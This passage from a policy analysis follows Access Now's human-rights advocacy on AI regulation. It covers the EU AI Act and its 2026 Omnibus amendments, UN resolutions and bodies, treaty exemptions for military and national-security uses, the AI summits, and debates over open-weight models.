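Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024. Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024), published the same day, called the law a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement. Leufer said EU officials had "set the lowest bar possible". Access Now objected to the incomplete bans, the secrecy for police and migration authorities, and a national security exemption that it considered broader than the EU treaties allow. It also said the Act created a separate regime for migrants, with far fewer rights and almost no access to a remedy. Even so, it promised to push for the strongest possible implementation.

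EDRi was less pessimistic. It feared that the Act would become a blueprint for allowing live facial recognition in public, since no EU country had explicitly done so before. But the Act had also established that some uses of AI are unacceptable, which industry and conservative lawmakers had resisted, and it left national parliaments free to pass stricter laws.

Several of the coalition's demands became law. The Act requires fundamental rights impact assessments for many high-risk uses, makes public authorities register the high-risk systems they use, and gives people a right to complain. Some of these changes first appeared in Parliament's draft report of April 2022, five months after the joint statement. Access Now's *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act* welcomed the complaint right and the register for public authorities as in line with that statement. The draft report also contained a partial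 ban on predictive policing but left out the impact assessments, which lawmakers added later.

This order of events is consistent with the campaign having had influence, but doesn't prove that it did. EDRi sees the partial ban in the Commission's first draft as a sign that lawmakers were already listening to Reclaim Your Face. But the campaign also had powerful allies with views of their own. Parliament had voted in 2021 for a ban on police biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance, and Germany's coalition government had called for an EU-wide ban. Access Now's explanation of its defeats is just as hard to test, because it blames "outrageous lobbying" by industry and law enforcement agencies without tying any particular change to a particular lobbyist.

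The campaigners had the most success with duties to assess systems and disclose their use, and the least where police or border agencies would have lost a tool. This suggests that government resistance mattered a lot, whatever companies did.

### After the bans took effect

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Police now break EU law if they scan a crowd live without a specific national law that allows it. Campaigners can cite this in a complaint or a court case, but it has not stopped governments from expanding facial recognition. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use the technology to identify people who attended. Rights groups argued that this violated the Act.

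The Act is weakest at the borders, where Access Now has turned to research on suppliers. Its *From cooperation to complicity*, published on 11 March 2026, lists the companies that pitched products at industry events held by Frontex (the EU's border agency), Europol (its police agency) and eu-LISA (which runs its large migration and security databases). The list covers more than 450 companies and 600 products or services, from events dating back to 2017. Most company presentations concerned "seamless" airport travel, including remote biometric identification and biometric gates. Others offered drones for border surveillance, or software to forecast crime and migration from large data sets.

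Large suppliers such as Airbus, Idemia and Thales attended repeatedly, while most companies attended only a few events. Access Now acknowledges that a pitch doesn't necessarily lead to a contract. The research shows which companies get access to the agencies, but showing that they influence the agencies would require matching their pitches with later purchases or policy changes.

### Article 6(3) and the AI Omnibus

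On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which reopened the Act before its high-risk rules had started to apply. The main change was a delay, under which systems that analyse CVs or assess loan applications would not face the full rules until December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). Access Now also objected to a less conspicuous change concerning companies that exempt themselves from the high-risk rules.

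The Act lists areas in which AI systems normally count as high-risk, such as hiring. But Article 6(3) lets a provider (the company that develops or sells a system) decide that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting job applications by language. The provider must document its reasoning but is then exempt from the high-risk duties. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, such as software that ranks candidates by their predicted performance.

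The exemption doesn't need prior approval. As a check, Article 49(2) requires the provider to register the exempted system in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to delete this duty. It estimated that registration took at most two and a half hours on average, so deleting it would save each company about €100.

Access Now, 51 other organisations and eight individuals, mostly academics, used that figure against the proposal in Access Now's open letter, *A call to EU legislators*. They argued that without the register, regulators would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, and could not notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another only six. They also argued that honest companies might lose business to rivals that avoided the rules, and that people affected by a system would not know there was an exemption to challenge.

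This is a good argument even for someone who finds the Act too strict. If companies may classify their own products, an inspector needs to know which ones to check, and €100 is a small price for that.

Parliament and the national governments kept the registration duty in their deal of 7 May 2026. The adopted text describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But the form will no longer include the summary of the provider's reasons or the list of countries where the system is on sale. The provider must still name the legal condition it relies on, so outsiders will be able to see that a company has exempted itself, but not its reasoning. The public entries also won't allow the comparison between countries that the signatories wanted.

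The campaign probably deserves some credit for this result, since it opposed deleting a specific duty and the negotiators kept it. But without a record of their reasons, nobody can tell whether the letter persuaded them or supported a view they already held.

The register, the safeguard that the campaigners saved, is also late. The duty to register still seems to apply from 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not change the start date of the article that contains it. However, Henning (2026) reported in Euractiv's *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the Commission will not have the database ready until the second half of 2027.

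### Why the campaigners still opposed the deal

Access Now and eight allies asked lawmakers to reject the whole package. In their joint analysis, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they welcomed the survival of the register and fundamental rights impact assessments but considered the losses greater. The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and policing moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028. AI in machinery will mostly follow separate product rules, which the groups thought unsuited to problems such as bias and worker monitoring.

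The delay may last much longer for some products. If a company sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly. The groups warned that this rewards companies for rushing products to market. Public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private employer could use an old hiring system indefinitely.

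They also opposed the way the law had changed, saying the Commission had relied heavily on discussions with industry without a robust impact assessment or a proper public consultation. They argued that if companies could get rules postponed before anyone had tried them, they would do the same with other digital laws. The groups even had doubts about the package's new bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They agreed that the harms were severe, but thought the rules on intimate images might be too broad and wanted lawmakers to add bans through the Act's normal review.

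Industry argued for a delay on the grounds that companies could not prepare properly. More than 110 EU-based businesses had sought a two-year pause, largely because official guidance and technical standards were missing, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The adopted text gives the same reason and adds that national authorities were not ready. In *Artificial Intelligence*, its statement on the final vote, the Council of the EU promised greater legal certainty and more consistent rules across the EU.

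The complaint about standards was fair. A company that has to test for bias needs to know how much testing is enough, and the Commission had missed its February deadline for guidance. EDRi and its allies answered that the EU should have supplied the guidance and properly funded the regulators. That would have been better, but the EU could hardly have done it in the few months left before August 2026. A short delay was therefore defensible, but the lack of standards doesn't justify letting companies stop publishing their reasons for exempting themselves.

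Some critics thought the Omnibus did too little for business. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In Raposo's view, the Omnibus changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time.

Parliament adopted the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). National governments adopted it on 29 June. The new regulation came into force in late July, days before the duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

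## Human rights demands at the UN and other international forums

Access Now has less leverage at the UN than it had in Brussels, where it could lobby elected lawmakers over a binding law. At the UN, diplomats negotiate texts that are mostly voluntary. A campaign group cannot vote or formally propose amendments, so it has to persuade a government to propose them.

### How a campaign group gets heard

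In July 2025 Laura O'Brien, a lawyer at Access Now, spoke at a consultation in New York on WSIS+20, the 20-year review of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. In Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2025), O'Brien asked for explicit references to human rights treaties, a formal role for the UN human rights office and a permanent Internet Governance Forum, the UN's open annual meeting on internet policy. The General Assembly made the forum permanent that December. Some governments had also asked for this at the consultation, and their requests probably mattered more than Access Now's.

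Speaking slots at UN forums are short, and registration can close quickly. When the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, speakers had one week to register, and the organisers planned to cut off microphones automatically when time ran out, according to the United Nations' *Concept Note High level Multi Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue* (2025). Groups therefore share the work. Access Now's *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security* endorsed a statement that a Kenyan group had made the day before about spyware and other threats. For the Dialogue's first full meeting, Access Now wrote a joint submission with 24 other members of the Global Digital Rights Coalition, according to Global Partners Digital's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026).

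Groups also hold side events around the official meetings. They choose the topic and the speakers, and diplomats can attend, but nobody negotiates a text there.

### Two resolutions and a compact

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, led by the United States. In July it adopted a second, led by China, on helping countries to build AI capacity. No country called for a vote on either, and neither is legally binding.

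The American resolution calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, or that pose undue risks to people's rights. Access Now praised this language but wanted the UN to name such systems, such as biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, and take concrete steps to prohibit them. Without a list, any government can claim that its own systems comply. The group also complained that neither resolution mentioned AI's environmental harms.

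Access Now has since reused the sentence. O'Brien asked the WSIS+20 negotiators to repeat it, because diplomats find it hard to reject wording their governments have already accepted. But the group overstated the sentence's force in its 2025 press release *AI Action Summit* by claiming that UN resolutions "prohibit" such systems.

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology, in September 2024. Access Now wanted the Compact to centre on human rights, UN agencies to assess how new technology would affect rights before buying it, and governments to give the UN human rights office more money. The Compact endorsed an advisory service on digital rights at that office, an idea the group supported, but Access Now still thought the overall state of AI governance was "anything but rosy".

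The Compact also led to two new UN bodies. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 12 February 2026, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in February 2026* (2026). The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual assessment, without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss AI governance. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes its main task as facilitating open and inclusive discussion, so it has no power to make rules. Access Now spoke at a consultation on both bodies in February 2025, according to its *Stakeholder* page.

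### Military and national security exemptions

Access Now mainly criticizes the 2024 texts for leaving out the most dangerous users of AI. Both General Assembly resolutions cover only the "non-military domain". China's resolution also states that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. The General Assembly later set the same limit for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

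In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened for signature its AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, to assess risks and to provide remedies. But it does not cover national defence, and countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Countries must also address the risks from private companies, but they can do so through measures other than the treaty's own duties.

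Access Now said that exemptions like these "make a mockery" of claims to promote rights-based governance. It quoted the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which had followed the negotiations and said that governments "blatantly ignored" calls to avoid blanket exemptions and hold companies to the same standard as public bodies. Access Now's starkest example was Israel, which signed the convention while using AI to select targets in Gaza. Military targeting is outside the treaty's scope, so the example doesn't show that Israel broke it, only that a government can sign without committing to much.

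Governments' reasons for the exclusions are partly institutional. The convention's explanatory report cites the Council of Europe's 1949 statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit. The UN discusses military AI separately, including in the informal exchanges of June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch wrote the briefing *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Governments also tend to treat national security as their own business and resist disclosing what their intelligence agencies do. The exclusion probably also made it easier for the United States and China to support each other's resolutions.

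The convention's defenders reply that armies and spies exempted from one treaty are still bound by other laws. The explanatory report notes that international law still covers defence. The treaty allows the national security exemption on the understanding that governments act consistently with their human rights obligations.

That reply is correct but incomplete. Existing law forbids an army to attack civilians, but it doesn't specify what records the army must keep of an algorithm's recommendations, or how a victim can find out that one was involved. The convention could have added such duties. The argument from the 1949 statute is also weaker than it looks, because the Council of Europe's own human rights convention has long applied to soldiers and intelligence agencies, and its court has ruled on the conduct of British troops in Iraq.

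Separate military talks would be a good answer if they produced rules. AP's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reports that on 25 August 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their 2023 appeal for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons. Even a treaty on such weapons might not cover software that recommends targets to a human officer. An intelligence agency that uses AI to watch its own citizens could fall outside both sets of talks.

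### The June 2026 statement on warfare

By 2026 Access Now wanted more than the removal of exemptions. It wrote a statement on AI in warfare with Amnesty International (Access Now, *Sign on form for statement on AI in warfare*, 2026) and published it on 15 June. The final signatories were 137 organisations, with Access Now listed first, and 165 individuals, many of them Google employees.

Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* calls on governments to halt the use of AI in military targeting and disclose how they already use it in hostilities. It also asks companies to stop supplying systems that generate targets, and to withhold AI for other military decisions until there is real human control and accountability. The signatories argue that having a person approve each strike is not currently a sufficient safeguard, for much the same reasons that Access Now gave the court in the Anthropic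 case.

They cite reports that the United States and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran within 48 hours, but acknowledge that AI's precise role is unclear. These reports are evidence that AI speeds up a bombing campaign, but they don't show whether each strike killed more civilians than it would have without AI. Testing the military claim that AI makes attacks more precise would require that information, and governments hold most of it, so the demand for disclosure is easier to defend than the demand for a complete halt.

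In Access Now's press release *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, Giulio Coppi, who works on humanitarian issues, said that military AI should either be designed to prevent harm to civilians or not be developed at all. His wording leaves more room than the statement does for a system that passes strict tests.

### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

The AI summits, which the British government started at Bletchley Park in 2023, are separate from the UN, and the host government decides whom to invite. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group critical of the AI industry, writes that organisers have consistently reserved the second day for closed-door talks between governments and companies, with very few civil society groups present.

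Before the Paris summit of February 2025, Access Now and other groups asked the organisers to deal with exploitation in the AI industry. The final declaration promised AI centred on human rights, transparency and sustainability. Access Now thought the declaration had "the right intentions" but no concrete action behind it, and called the summit a missed opportunity. Access Now attended with some of its partners, but complained that the organisers had invited few civil society groups, especially from the Global Majority (its term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East). A new coalition on sustainable AI had no binding rules and no money. Access Now did welcome Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest.

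At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Access Now and Global Partners Digital organised an official session on AI and cybersecurity, with speakers from the Danish foreign ministry, the messaging service Signal and the OECD (Access Now, 2026). The evening before, Access Now held an event outside the official programme with AI Now and the Aapti Institute to discuss "what is being left unsaid in official rooms".

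The summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), doesn't mention human rights or military AI. It deals mainly with access to AI, skills, science and energy efficiency, and describes its initiatives as voluntary. It was easy to endorse because it required nothing of the countries that did so. There were ninety of them, including China, Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris.

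Access Now's allies disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) says such gatherings are largely irrelevant to binding protections for rights. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, academics, investors and rights groups, was more positive about the summit, the first in a Global Majority country. Its *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* credits the hosts with including more diverse perspectives in the official programme, and says many people welcomed the declaration's focus on access. Access Now and its allies had a better place at this summit than at the one in Paris, but the declaration was weaker on rights.

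### Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva with a broader mandate than the New Delhi declaration. The Dialogue's seven official themes include human rights, capacity-building and open AI models (Centre for Communication Governance and Global Network Initiative, 2026). In their joint submission, Access Now and its coalition had asked for real participation by outside groups, close links to existing UN work and a focused agenda based on international law.

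Franco Giandana Gigena, a policy analyst at Access Now, spoke in the session on human rights on 7 July. Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026) makes four points:

- The Dialogue should reflect the views of the Global Majority alongside those of the leading AI powers. Developers should balance safeguards with "meaningful openness", so that Global Majority countries can build their own technical capacity.
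- Governments should adopt binding standards and global mechanisms to regulate surveillance technology and AI, which they use against protesters, journalists and human rights defenders.
- Governments and companies should halt the development and use of AI tools that facilitate violations of human rights law and the laws of war.
- Global Majority regions and "middle powers" should pool their resources and work together.

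The Dialogue could not deliver on the second and third points because it cannot adopt binding standards and its mandate excludes military AI. Access Now could still put its demands on record before governments that might pursue them elsewhere. Some governments already agreed with parts of its programme. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, called for human rights impact assessments, independent scrutiny and access to remedies, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*. But in New Delhi, the White House's Michael Kratsios had opposed the whole Dialogue, and any global standard would be much weaker without the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

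On 31 July Access Now's coalition and four others published an assessment, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), with recommendations for making future Dialogues more inclusive and effective. The Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter* (2026), which 80 organisations and experts endorsed in October, also supports rights-based rules but favours several linked initiatives over a comprehensive treaty and one global regulator. The Geneva statement calls for binding standards but does not specify how many treaties they would need, so it is compatible with either approach.

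Access Now returned to the subject in September with a side event during the week when world leaders meet at the General Assembly in New York. The event was called *From surveillance to governance: recentering human rights in the UN AI agenda* (2026). The word "recentering" suggests that Access Now thought the UN had moved away from human rights.

### Openness and capacity-building

Giandana Gigena's first point in Geneva seems to contradict the 2024 essay, in which Access Now listed capacity-building among the things that drew attention away from AI's harms. Access Now called the wish to spread AI's benefits "understandable", but said that much of the international debate had come to focus on access to computing power, data and talent. It thought this focus suited companies that wanted to avoid regulation.

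The two positions can be compatible, since the essay objects to capacity-building as a substitute for rules and the Geneva statement asks for both. Governments in New Delhi did what the essay had warned about, agreeing on access to AI without mentioning rights. Capacity can also help protect rights, because a regulator that cannot test an AI system has to trust the seller's description of it. Giandana Gigena told the Dialogue that people need "agency" as well as access, meaning some control over how the technology develops.

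Still, the emphasis has changed, and the first of Access Now's demands now includes capacity. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026) presents openness as a path to long-term independence. Access Now's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists two posts the group published in 2026 about LatamGPT, a language model made in and for Latin America.

Openness alone may not bring independence. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the trained model for anyone to download and adapt, but often keep the training data and methods private. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* observes that Chinese companies make the most widely used open-weight models, so Europeans who adopt them uncritically would replace one dependency with another. The same applies to countries with less money and computing power than Europe. The Digital Public Goods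 Alliance (2026), which promotes open technology, told the Dialogue's organisers that openness must come with governance that addresses concentrated power, worker exploitation and environmental harm.

A more serious objection is that open models also help attackers. Once a developer publishes a model, it cannot take back the copies or see what people do with them, and users can remove many safeguards with further training. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* acknowledges that malicious people can abuse open models, but argues that they can abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. Scrutiny does help researchers find flaws, but a company can fix a flaw in a closed model for everyone, whereas an attacker can keep using an old copy of an open one. The danger therefore depends on what the model can do. Publishing a small translation model adds little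 risk, while publishing one that can find and exploit software flaws adds much more.

Access Now calls for "necessary safeguards" and "meaningful openness", which allows for this distinction, but it doesn't specify where to draw the line. Its position on warfare makes the problem harder, because the June statement relies partly on companies refusing to supply armies, as Anthropic refused some uses of Claude. An army or police force that downloads an open model doesn't need a supplier, so no company can refuse.
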